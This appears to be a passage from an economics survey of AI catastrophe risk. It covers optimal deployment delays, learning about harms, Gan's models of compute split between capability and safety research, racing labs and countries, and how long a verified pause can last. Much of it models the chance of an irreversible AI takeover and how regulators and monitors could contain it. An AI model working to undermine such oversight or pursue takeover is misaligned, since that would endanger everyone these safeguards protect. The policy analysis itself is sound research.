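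In this model, humanity should eventually deploy even a very dangerous system, because a constant background hazard would otherwise make extinction certain. This conclusion doesn't hold if the hazard would decline without the system. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard follows a Kuznets curve and society has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely without such a system. A system that ended all other dangers would then be worth deploying only if its own risk of causing extinction were below 35 percent.

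A government that fears for its own survival will accept a higher deployment risk. If it faces a 1 percent annual chance of destruction in a nuclear war, it will deploy once the risk falls to about 9 percent. Publishing a safety technique could then do harm. If the technique lowers the deployment risk from 12 percent to 8, the government will deploy at once, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait another 20 years.

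Bostrom counts only people alive today, including those who die during the wait. With his death rates of 1 in 40 a year before superintelligence and 1 in 1,400 after it, the general formula reproduces his optimal delays. The last column adds a 3 percent discount rate.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Wait from 50%, with discounting |
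|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | never launch |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless when progress is very slow, unless the risk is extreme, and very fast progress removes the need for a long wait. Discounting lengthens the delays because most of the benefit is extra life centuries from now, which a discounting planner values much less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the delay in the middle of the last column falls from 11.3 to 6.7 years.

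If safety improves by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's planner launches at a risk of 19 percent and Binder's at about 1 percent. The gap comes mainly from the hazard during the wait, which is 2.5 percent a year for Bostrom and 0.1 percent for Binder. A planner who values future generations and expects births to replace the people who die is much closer to Binder's. Bostrom has replied to critics that he wouldn't endorse the narrower view all things considered, and that he studies it as one part of a more complex ethics.

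The death rate during the wait could also change. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise mortality than to lower it quickly, since new weapons may spread faster than new medicines. But if effective anti-ageing treatments came first, people alive today could wait much longer for a safe launch.

### Learning with time or through use

In these models, D falls because researchers make the technology safer. Waiting can also be worthwhile when the technology doesn't change, if people learn in the meantime whether it is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back, and the damage they cause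 grows with the technology's capabilities.

The planner should switch a sector over when the extra output is worth more than

p · λ · η · (the loss if the sector is locked in)

where p is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which a real harm would show itself, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Every year without a disaster lowers p. Acemoglu and Lensman start p at 20 percent and set λ at 5 percent a year. After 20 quiet years p is 8 percent, and after 40 it is 3 percent. The sectors with the least potential for damage switch first and the others follow as confidence grows.

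With η at one half and yearly damage of one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth slows adoption because the locked-in damage grows too. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the present value of permanent damage is 71 times its initial yearly amount if the damage grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 percent.

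This comparison is sensitive to the discount rate because 3.8 percent is so close to it. If the discount rate is 5 percent, the adoption rule gives about 36 years for the slower technology and 32 for the faster one. Adoption is still gradual, but the paradox about growth no longer appears in this example.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) changes the assumption about how society learns of harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society discovers harms at the same rate regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which society can discover a harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

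His model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, also causes damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful and a fraction x of the economy adopts it in the first period, society detects the harm before the second period with probability x. The table uses a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9 between the periods. In the last column, a laboratory has an even chance of detecting the harm without any adoption.

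| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption with no learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0 |
| 28% | 0 | 100% | 42% | 0 |

At a 28 percent chance of harm, AI does more harm than good on average, so nobody should adopt it if society can't learn from doing so. If society can learn and can reverse adoption, it should adopt AI everywhere to find out whether it is harmful, since any harm lasts only one period. With these numbers, universal adoption remains the best choice up to a 39 percent chance of harm. (The formula for this limit in Gans's January 2024 manuscript gives 61 percent, because it has a minus sign in the denominator where his derivation requires a plus.) If adoption is irreversible, society should run a partial trial. If laboratories can detect the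 harm, it should wait.

Irreversibility therefore isn't enough to justify delay. At a 28 percent chance of harm, the two irreversible columns differ only in where the information comes from, yet the best level of AI adoption is 42 percent of the economy in one and zero in the other. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* concludes from Gans's paper that the case for a pause depends on learning during it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might teach society about misuse and suggest that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

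Gans's argument for speed is strongest for the harms he mainly has in mind, such as misinformation or lost jobs. Society can observe these harms on a large scale and still respond. Extinction leaves no second period to act on the lesson, so learning by doing helps against it only if smaller failures give warning first.

### Building the system before pausing

Developers can also finish a system and study it before releasing it. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest then, because researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after the system is ready, at 25 percent a year for the next year, at 5 percent for the five years after that, and at 2 percent from then on. The first two phases together cut the risk roughly in half.

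The best pause usually ends when one of these phases does. The pause lasts 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more. The timing of a pause therefore matters as well as its length. In another scenario, society would normally take five years to reach the same point, with risk falling by only 5 percent a year. Bostrom sums up the best strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": starting from a 20 percent risk, his planner would rather skip those five years and then pause for 1.3 years.

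That strategy depends on Bostrom's assumption that a burst of progress will follow the system's completion. It also requires developers to hold back a finished system. His launch risk covers only deployment, so in his model building the system and keeping it for study add no danger.

Bostrom also adds tests that give imperfect evidence of how dangerous a finished system is. The planner initially considers seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, equally likely. A new test becomes available each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The planner can launch early after reassuring results and wait longer after worrying ones.

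Better information can lead to a shorter or longer wait and a riskier or safer launch. In one scenario, tests shorten the average delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. In another, they lengthen the average delay from 1.5 years to 3 and lower the average risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. The planner is better off with tests in every scenario, by at most 3.6 percent.

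## Safety research as a stock of knowledge in AI development

The models of waiting assume that risk falls at some rate while society holds back. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not Joshua Gans), models the research that makes it fall. In two papers from late 2026, a single AI laboratory divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, making its AI models more capable and making them safer. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that protects against every later AI model. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, by contrast, safety lasts only as long as society keeps paying for it. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), applies Gan's model to competing labs.

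### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for slowing American AI development. The inputs concern a "takeoff", the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the group's worked example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could lower that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe.

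It suggests four ways for a government to slow the leading companies:

- a temporary pause, with all compute serving customers
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish
- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a ceiling on risk, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month, with independent assessors judging the risk

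The AI Futures Project thinks that the risk ceiling would be the best of these if a government could carry it out competently.

### How knowledge lowers the hazard

Let F be the capability of the lab's best model, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. Let K be the lab's compute and Z its stock of safety knowledge. The lab gives a share q of its compute to capability research and a share s to safety research, and customers get the remaining share i. With time in months, Gan's scenario is

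Ḟ = m(F) · √(qK)

Ż = 0.086 · a · y(s), where y(s) = ½ + ½ · √(s/0.05)

δ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−Z)

The first equation gives the speed of progress. Compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does, and quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles the speed of that research. The term m(F) rises tenfold over the takeoff because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. At full speed, the lab therefore needs 15 months to get halfway and three more to finish.

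The second equation gives the growth of safety knowledge. The productivity of safety research, a, is 1 in the baseline. The function y(s) is the rate of learning divided by the rate when safety gets its usual 5 percent of compute. At that usual rate, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since it comes from studying models already in use. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has steeply diminishing returns. Giving safety research all of the lab's compute, 20 times the usual amount, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

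In the hazard equation, h(F) is the state risk per month and k(F) is the transition risk per unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge, Z, multiplies both by e^(−Z), so adding 0.69 to Z halves both risks from then on.

At the usual 5 percent share, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes, so Gan infers this figure by treating the AI Futures Project's 40 percent as the result of a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff, with the usual safety research continuing. The pause would have to lower cumulative risk from 1.39 to 0.51, so the year's research would have to remove almost two-thirds of the later risk.

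That probably gives research too much credit, because the 40 percent risk assumes a regime in which companies would also withdraw misaligned models, choose safer designs and monitor their systems more closely. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds that if a year's pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the estimated productivity of research would be 30 percent lower under the same method.

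### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

In the first paper, Gan examines whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the hazard and a deadline for development. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Under the deadline, each level of capability can arrive at most 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The takeoff can therefore last up to 30 months.

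With no safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. Even with all compute in safety research, getting it down to the ceiling takes more than half of the time allowed:

2.82/0.0492 ≈ 57, which is 5.84 halvings

0.693/(0.086 × 2.74) ≈ 2.94 months per halving

5.84 × 2.94 ≈ 17.2 months

If research were half as productive, this would take 34 months and miss the deadline. Below 57 percent of baseline productivity (17.2/30), the lab cannot keep both promises under any plan. The true limit may be higher, because the lab also needs some compute to develop the model.

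Total risk can be high even if both promises are kept. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the cumulative hazard would be 1.48, which means a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A plan is much safer than that only if it keeps the hazard well below the ceiling for most of the takeoff.

### Learn, then replay

Gan proposes a plan called "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't advance capability. It then follows the full-speed development path exactly a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent. In the main version, the other 87.5 percent goes to safety research. At baseline productivity, safety knowledge by the end of the takeoff is

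12 × 0.236 + 18 × 0.223 ≈ 6.84

The plan needs 4.74, enough to divide the hazard by 115. That factor is twice the earlier 57 because a lab moving at full pace also faces a transition hazard as large as the state hazard. The plan therefore works if safety research has at least 4.74/6.84, or 69 percent, of its baseline productivity. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the baseline, Gan's results don't show whether any plan could work.

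The paper's headline result is that learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe at the lowest productivity at which the plan works, compared with 75 percent at full speed and baseline productivity. The next table compares the plans at the same productivity. Its last column also drops the assumption that all danger ends with the takeoff. Instead, the final model's state hazard continues while the lab returns to its usual amount of safety research. The 88 percent and the last column are calculated from Gan's equations.

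| Productivity of safety research | Full speed | Learn-then-replay | Learn-then-replay if danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 2% | 5% |
| 69% of baseline | 88% | 8% | 39% |

Gan assumes the danger ends there because an expert-level AI still under human control could help make its successors safe. If it couldn't, a lab that had only just met the ceiling would still have a model with a hazard of about 2.5 percent a month.

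The plan gives up 13 percent of the value of five years' services to customers, although they get nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is small because compute and model quality grow so quickly that most of the five-year value comes near the end. If the full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, the loss would be 43 percent. A regulator who was sure of at least the baseline productivity could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning and some service to customers afterwards. This would give up 4.1 percent of the five-year value and leave a risk of 8 percent.

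Gan finds the same productivity limits when the full-speed risk starts at 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75 percent, with the ceiling tightened to match. The assumption that lessons from early models protect fully against much stronger ones matters more. If half of the knowledge lost its value over the takeoff, learn-then-replay would need 107 percent of the baseline productivity.

### Comparing the pacing options

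Gan also simulates the AI Futures Project's four options, each adjusted to delay development by a year. The last row of the table is a variant of the pause in which the compute for capability research moves to safety. The hazards are rescaled so that the full-speed risk is 75 percent in every column.

| Rule | Baseline productivity | A quarter of baseline | Productivity triples during the takeoff |
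|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Pause, all compute to customers | 63% | 69% | 62% |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 60% | 12% |
| Only older models for AI research | 68% | 87% | 56% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65% | over 99% | 10% |
| Pause, with more safety research | 20% | 54% | 20% |

The ceiling does badly in the first two columns because most of the delay it causes comes late, when each extra month with a dangerous model adds a lot of state risk. In this simulation, the lab develops at full speed until the hazard reaches the ceiling, and only then moves compute from capability research to safety. If safety research is weak, the lab learns too little during the delay to make up for the added risk.

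The AI Futures Project argues that late slowdowns are the most valuable, partly because AI systems are smarter by then and can help with safety research. The table supports that view if productivity triples during the takeoff, in which case the ceiling becomes the best of these rules. At baseline productivity, learn-then-replay does much better while respecting the same ceiling, because the lab starts its safety work long before the ceiling would force it to.

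### Who should give up compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. It limits customers' loss to 11.5 percent of the services they would receive during a full-speed takeoff, or about two months' worth.

Taking compute from customers immediately reduces the services they receive. Taking it from capability research delays better models and the end of the takeoff, when the lab no longer needs compute for that research and may be able to use it to serve customers. But slower development also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability.

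The next table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of the lab's compute into safety, once customers have given up the full two months' worth of services. It converts the paper's cost figures into days of average service during the takeoff.

| Who gives up the compute | Cut in cumulative risk | Services lost | Cut per day of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 7 days | 0.0048 |
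| Capability research, if customers can use its compute after the takeoff | 0.041 | 12 days | 0.0035 |
| Capability research, if they can't | 0.041 | 6 days | 0.0063 |

The compute for safety research should come from customers alone if they can use at least 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the takeoff, when capability research frees up its share. If they can't use that much, they lose less from a delay, and some of the compute should also come from capability research.

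This answer depends on capability research's starting share of compute. If that share is more than 64 percent instead of 50, slowing capability research causes little delay, and it should give up some compute regardless of what happens after the takeoff. The paper cites Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. It concludes that Anthropic should slow capability research rather than ration customers further. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

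The more quickly extra services lose value, the greater the loss from continuing to take compute from customers who have little left. If the safety programme is large enough, some of its compute should therefore come from capability research. This makes little difference for the small programme in the main comparison, where taking compute from both capability research and customer services lowers the risk by less than one percentage point more than the best plan that takes compute only from customer services.

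### Why safety work should come early

The timing of safety work matters more. If the extra compute for safety research comes out of customer services and the shares stay constant, safety research can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent of compute, which lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent. For the same loss of services, the lab could instead give safety about a quarter of its compute for the first 12 months and then return to 5 percent, which lowers the risk to 52 percent. A more finely adjusted schedule, which starts with over a third of compute in safety, lowers it to 51 percent. When the full-speed risk is 25 percent, constant shares lower it to 16 percent and the finely adjusted schedule lowers it to 14 percent.

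Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger, because three-quarters of the risk of developing at full speed comes in the last three months. Customers also lose less when the lab devotes compute to safety research early. A quarter of the lab's compute at the start is only an eighth as much as a quarter of it 18 months later, and the early models are less useful to customers.

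The paper combines these effects in an equation for the ratio of safety compute to customer compute, s/i. If the productivity of safety research is constant, the ratio's best growth rate is

−2δ/X′ − G − μḞ + 2ρ

Here X′ is the cumulative risk still ahead, G is the growth rate of compute, μḞ is the growth rate of model quality and ρ is the discount rate. The first term is negative because each month leaves less risk for new knowledge to reduce. Compute grows at a continuous rate of 11.6 percent a month, while discounting adds back only 0.5 percent, so the ratio should fall by at least 10 percent a month. The ratio would rise only if safety research became more than three times as productive during the takeoff, and did so quickly enough to outweigh the decline in remaining risk.

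In Jones's and Aschenbrenner's growth models, society shifts effort toward safety as it gets richer, provided that the value of extra consumption falls fast enough. The paper attributes its opposite result to three assumptions:

- The budget gives customers' services the same weight at every date, even as customers receive far more of them.
- Danger ends with the takeoff, so safety research has less and less risk left to reduce.
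- Learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety and not on the amount, so the lab gains nothing by waiting until it has more.

The valuation of services matters most. The paper values them by their square root, equivalent to a γ of 0.5, whereas safety takes over in the growth models only when γ is above 1. The paper's appendix gives a more general equation. If γ is 2 and capability research keeps a constant share, the growth of compute raises the ratio by 23 percent a month at the start of the takeoff, while the shrinking risk ahead lowers it by only about 1 percent. Safety's share would then rise at first, as it does in the growth models.

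The other two assumptions matter less for timing. If some danger continued after the takeoff, the ratio would still fall, but more slowly. If learning depended on the square root of compute, the growth of compute would drop out of the equation, but the other effects would still favour early work.

Danger that continues after the takeoff has a much larger effect on the risk itself. If a quarter of the final model's state hazard remained, the full-speed risk would be 96 percent, and the constant-share plan would lower it only to 85 percent.

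A regulator can choose the shares without knowing how productive safety research is, because in the cases the paper tests, the best constant shares are almost the same whether productivity is high or low. The benefit still depends on productivity, and at a quarter of the baseline level, nearly the same shares lower the risk only from 98 to 97 percent.

Whether safety research also makes models more capable matters more. A regulator who has to fix the shares without knowing this could leave the risk almost 6 percentage points higher than necessary. The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could reliably tell safety research from capability research. It would instead make companies publish the code and results from their safety compute, so that a company that used this compute to improve its models would share the improvements with its competitors.

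## Safety spending when firms and countries compete

The planner in the growth models pays for all of a society's safety and receives all of the benefit. A firm that makes its AI safer pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, including its rivals. Safety is therefore a public good, and private actors spend too little on it. Governments have a similar problem, because much of their safety spending would protect other countries and future generations. Andrew Leigh's lecture for the Australian Treasury gives both reasons to expect too little investment in preventing extinction.

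### Two firms and a shared risk

Suppose that two firms are each worth $1 trillion and that a catastrophe would destroy both. If they spend a total of X billion dollars on safety, the risk is

D = 10% × e^(−X/20)

The first $1 billion of safety spending lowers the risk by about half a percentage point, which is worth about $5 billion to each firm. Each firm wants more spending until another $1 billion saves it only $1 billion. That happens when total spending reaches $32 billion and the risk is 2 percent. A single owner of both firms would have $2 trillion at stake and would spend $46 billion, which would lower the risk to 1 percent.

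Neither firm can close this gap by itself. If one raises its spending from $16 billion to $23 billion, the other's best response is to cut its own from $16 billion to $9 billion, and the risk stays at 2 percent.

Competition makes safety more expensive if safety work slows a firm down. Suppose that $500 billion of the firms' combined value is a prize for finishing first, and that each $1 billion a firm spends on safety lowers its chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points. Spending $1 billion on safety then costs the firm about $1.5 billion, because its expected winnings fall by $0.5 billion. A single owner of both firms would ignore the prize, since one of them wins it in any case. The last row of the table shows the choice of a government that values 330 million American lives at $7.5 million each.

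| Who decides | Total safety spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms racing for the prize | $24 billion | 3% |
| Two firms without a prize | $32 billion | 2% |
| A single owner of both firms | $46 billion | 1% |
| A government that counts American lives | $188 billion | 0.0008% |

Cooperation between the firms would help, but most of the shortfall comes from losses that neither firm bears. To bring the racing firms up to the single owner's level of safety, a government would have to subsidize the entire cost of their safety work, because the work would still reduce their chances of winning.

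Liability is another possible remedy. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and finds that the prospect of shared ruin doesn't affect rivals' decisions about when to deploy, because a firm that would be destroyed in a catastrophe whoever caused it gains nothing by letting its rival go first. A penalty that falls only on the firm responsible would affect those decisions, and Tan calculates how large it would have to be to make waiting worthwhile. Since nobody could collect the penalty after extinction, a government would have to charge firms in advance for the risk they create, which requires a way to measure that risk.

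### A prize for arriving first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds competition to Gan's model of AI development. Three labs each choose a constant share of compute for capability research, while safety research stays at 5 percent. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize.

The labs' choices depend on what they demand in return for a month's delay. If one rule slows all three, nobody loses ground, and delay costs only the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. The labs would together accept any delay that lowers cumulative hazard by more than 0.0025 a month. A lab that slows down alone also loses 2.5 percent of its expected value a month through worse odds of winning, for a total cost of 2.75 percent. It removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by slowing together.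 It therefore slows only if the industry-wide reduction would be at least

3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25% a month

This is 33 times what the labs would demand under a common rule. The table shows the results.

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
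| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18-month race is an input to the model. Gan sets the contest's strength so that three labs choose to give half their compute to capability research, which means a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan then infers that the prize explains most of the difference between racing and the common rule, but the prize's share depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk, while removing it after the labs count all the hazard they cause closes only 39 percent. The average of these two figures is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of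 75.

Gan's policy conclusion is firmer than this decomposition. A limit on research speed has to bind every lab. If only one lab slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent when every lab follows the rule. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also leaves the risk high. If every lab has to give safety 25 percent of its compute, the labs raise capability research to the remaining 75 percent, and the risk is still 54 percent. Adding a common speed limit to the same safety requirement lowers the risk to 4 percent.

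Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed or set penalties. In the model, the accord can lower risk by improving safety work, but it does not remove the incentive to race.

If labs published all their capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead, so they would also slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

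### Racing for something not worth having

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Like Gan, they find that risk rises with the number of competitors, because competition shifts the industry's resources toward speed. Once the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

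Firms can end up racing to build AGI even when each would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 30, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. A firm that builds AGI alone can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −2, so it would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going ahead, the firm can expect −9 from staying out and −5.5 from joining with an even chance of winning, so it does better to join. In the Harris School of Public Policy's (2026) account of the paper, Dziuda gives the same reason for racing, which is that the firms will suffer from a catastrophe whether they take part or not. Bueno de Mesquita adds that this may be why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing heavily, since rules for the whole industry would relieve the pressure on each firm.

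The paper's policy proposals include consolidation, regulation of resources, commitments to slower development, and a cautious public AI project. Limiting compute doesn't always help. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk from AGI depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, firms may use some of the extra resources for safety, so Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain.

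The models differ on how rivals respond to one firm's restraint. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a credible commitment to safety should lead competitors to slow down too. But in the two-firm spending example above, the rival cuts its safety budget, which cancels the benefit. In Gan's model, rivals slow somewhat if one lab cuts its research sharply, but a small cut can make them speed up if the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's value. Anyone arguing for voluntary leadership on safety therefore needs evidence about how rivals would react.

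Competition can also make firms deploy AI too slowly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that first-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from rivals' experiments at no cost to themselves.

### When rivals slow down without a government

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examine when two profit-seeking firms would slow down on their own. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger unless the leading firm gets ahead of safety, in which case both firms face a hazard rate of catastrophe until safety catches up. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at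 rate β with its rival's.

When both firms race, their profits grow (1 − g)(α − β) faster than when both keep pace with safety, and they prefer racing if the hazard rate is below this difference. A firm that keeps pace with safety while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. If the hazard rate is below this higher figure, the firm's best reply is to race too.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the hazard rate thresholds are 0.5 and 1 per arbitrary unit of time. Between them, both racing and pacing are stable. At a hazard rate of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 16 percent more to each firm than racing, but neither firm can gain by slowing down alone. Above 1, pacing remains stable but constant racing does not.

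A less dangerous technology can therefore have a worse outcome. At a hazard rate of 0.4, the firms can't sustain pacing. If they race forever, they stay ahead of safety, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. At a hazard rate of 1.2, fear of losing their profits can keep them level with safety, where there is no risk. The firms count only their profits, so they may accept the lower hazard even when it is disastrous for the public.

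Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, the firm can build a lead before they react. Suppose the hazard rate is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, pacing can work with a deployment lag of up to 0.61 units of time if that rate is 0.9, but only up to 0.09 if it is 0.6. They recommend making internal progress visible, for instance through independent evaluators inside the companies. Faster safety research also helps. If its speed, g, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

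### How long an agreement between countries can last

Countries have the same difficulty, and no authority above them can limit how fast they move. A RAND model of the international race suggests that they will continue to have incentives to accelerate.

*Agreements Have a Clock* studies a verified pause between a leading country and a follower. Each country receives 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances receives 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and leaves the other with 0.6. If the other country detects the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both receive 1. With q as the chance of timely detection, secret development doesn't pay if

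3.2 × (1 − q) + 1 × q ≤ 2.5

which requires q to be at least 32 percent.

How much monitoring a pause requires depends on how long a country has to respond. In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. About four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this source disappears as the gap closes. However, compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up faster the later it began. A programme that began after one year of pause would need 8.6 months to catch up, falling to 5.7 months after two years.

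A shorter response time requires more intensive monitoring, and neither country will accept monitoring costs above the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. With the monitoring costs Gan assumes, the agreement stops being worthwhile 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Matching the two countries' safety research extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement with the same payoffs and costs would also fail immediately. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" for the United States and China includes a five-year pause.

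These dates are only illustrations, because Gan has no evidence for the countries' payoffs. Deterrence is also weaker than it sounds, because a secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time at the minimum level of monitoring. The payoffs also assume that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, but in Gan's simulation, a follower that overtook the leader during a 36-month pause would reach the final level of capability second, because the leader would pass it again after restarting.

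The benefit of a pause depends on when the danger is assumed to end. If the danger from both countries ends once the first completes the takeoff, a two-year mutual pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. If the second country's development remains dangerous until it also completes the takeoff, the risk after the same pause is 79 percent.

Foreign competition also undermines the domestic speed limit in Gan's paper on labs. That rule gives capability research 0.06 percent of compute, but in the international model the leader needs about 0.86 percent to stay ahead of a racing follower. Some weaker domestic rules, including a monthly risk ceiling, lower the leader's risk but raise global risk, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability.

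### How bad policy can be before growth stops helping

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimistic results hold only if policymakers eventually weigh consumption against safety at the margin, which competing firms and countries don't do on their own.

Suppose that policy gives the value of civilisation, V, only a fraction f of its proper weight. The condition for spending becomes

C^(1−γ) = β · δ · f · V

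Safety spending then starts later, and the hazard rate peaks at a higher level. The next table gives approximate results from the simulation, in which today is year 75.

| Weight on civilisation, f | Year when safety spending begins | Peak hazard rate per year | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.18% | 65% |
| 1/2 | 122 | 0.28% | 50% |
| 1/10 | 181 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 1/100 | about 300 | about 10% | effectively 0 |

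In every row, the hazard rate eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, as it does under the planner. A constant error in policy therefore never makes catastrophe certain, but a large one leaves almost no chance of avoiding it. If the weight instead shrank by 0.5 percent a year or more, the hazard rate would never fall and catastrophe would be certain.

Even with a constant error, policy tightens as society gets richer, so faster growth still shortens the dangerous period. The case for acceleration would weaken if growth made competition fiercer and so lowered f.

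In the two-firm example, each firm gives safety about 1/2,500 of the weight the government gives it. The growth models' favourable odds therefore depend on regulation making up nearly all of that difference.

### Recommended and actual spending

Jones's minimum for safety spending, 1 percent of GDP a year, is roughly $290 billion for the United States. His later, more defensible figure is $100 billion. Shulman and Thornley's broader programme would cost about $40 billion a year.

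Ord estimated explicit spending on reducing existential risk in 2020 at about $100 million, one four-hundredth of the annual cost of the programme Shulman and Thornley propose. His figure predates the recent growth of AI companies and covers all existential risks, so it is not a usable estimate of AI safety spending in 2026. Gan assumes in a scenario that labs give safety 5 percent of their compute, but this is not a measurement. Even if explicit spending had risen a hundredfold since 2020, to $10 billion a year, it would be only a quarter of what Shulman and Thornley propose.

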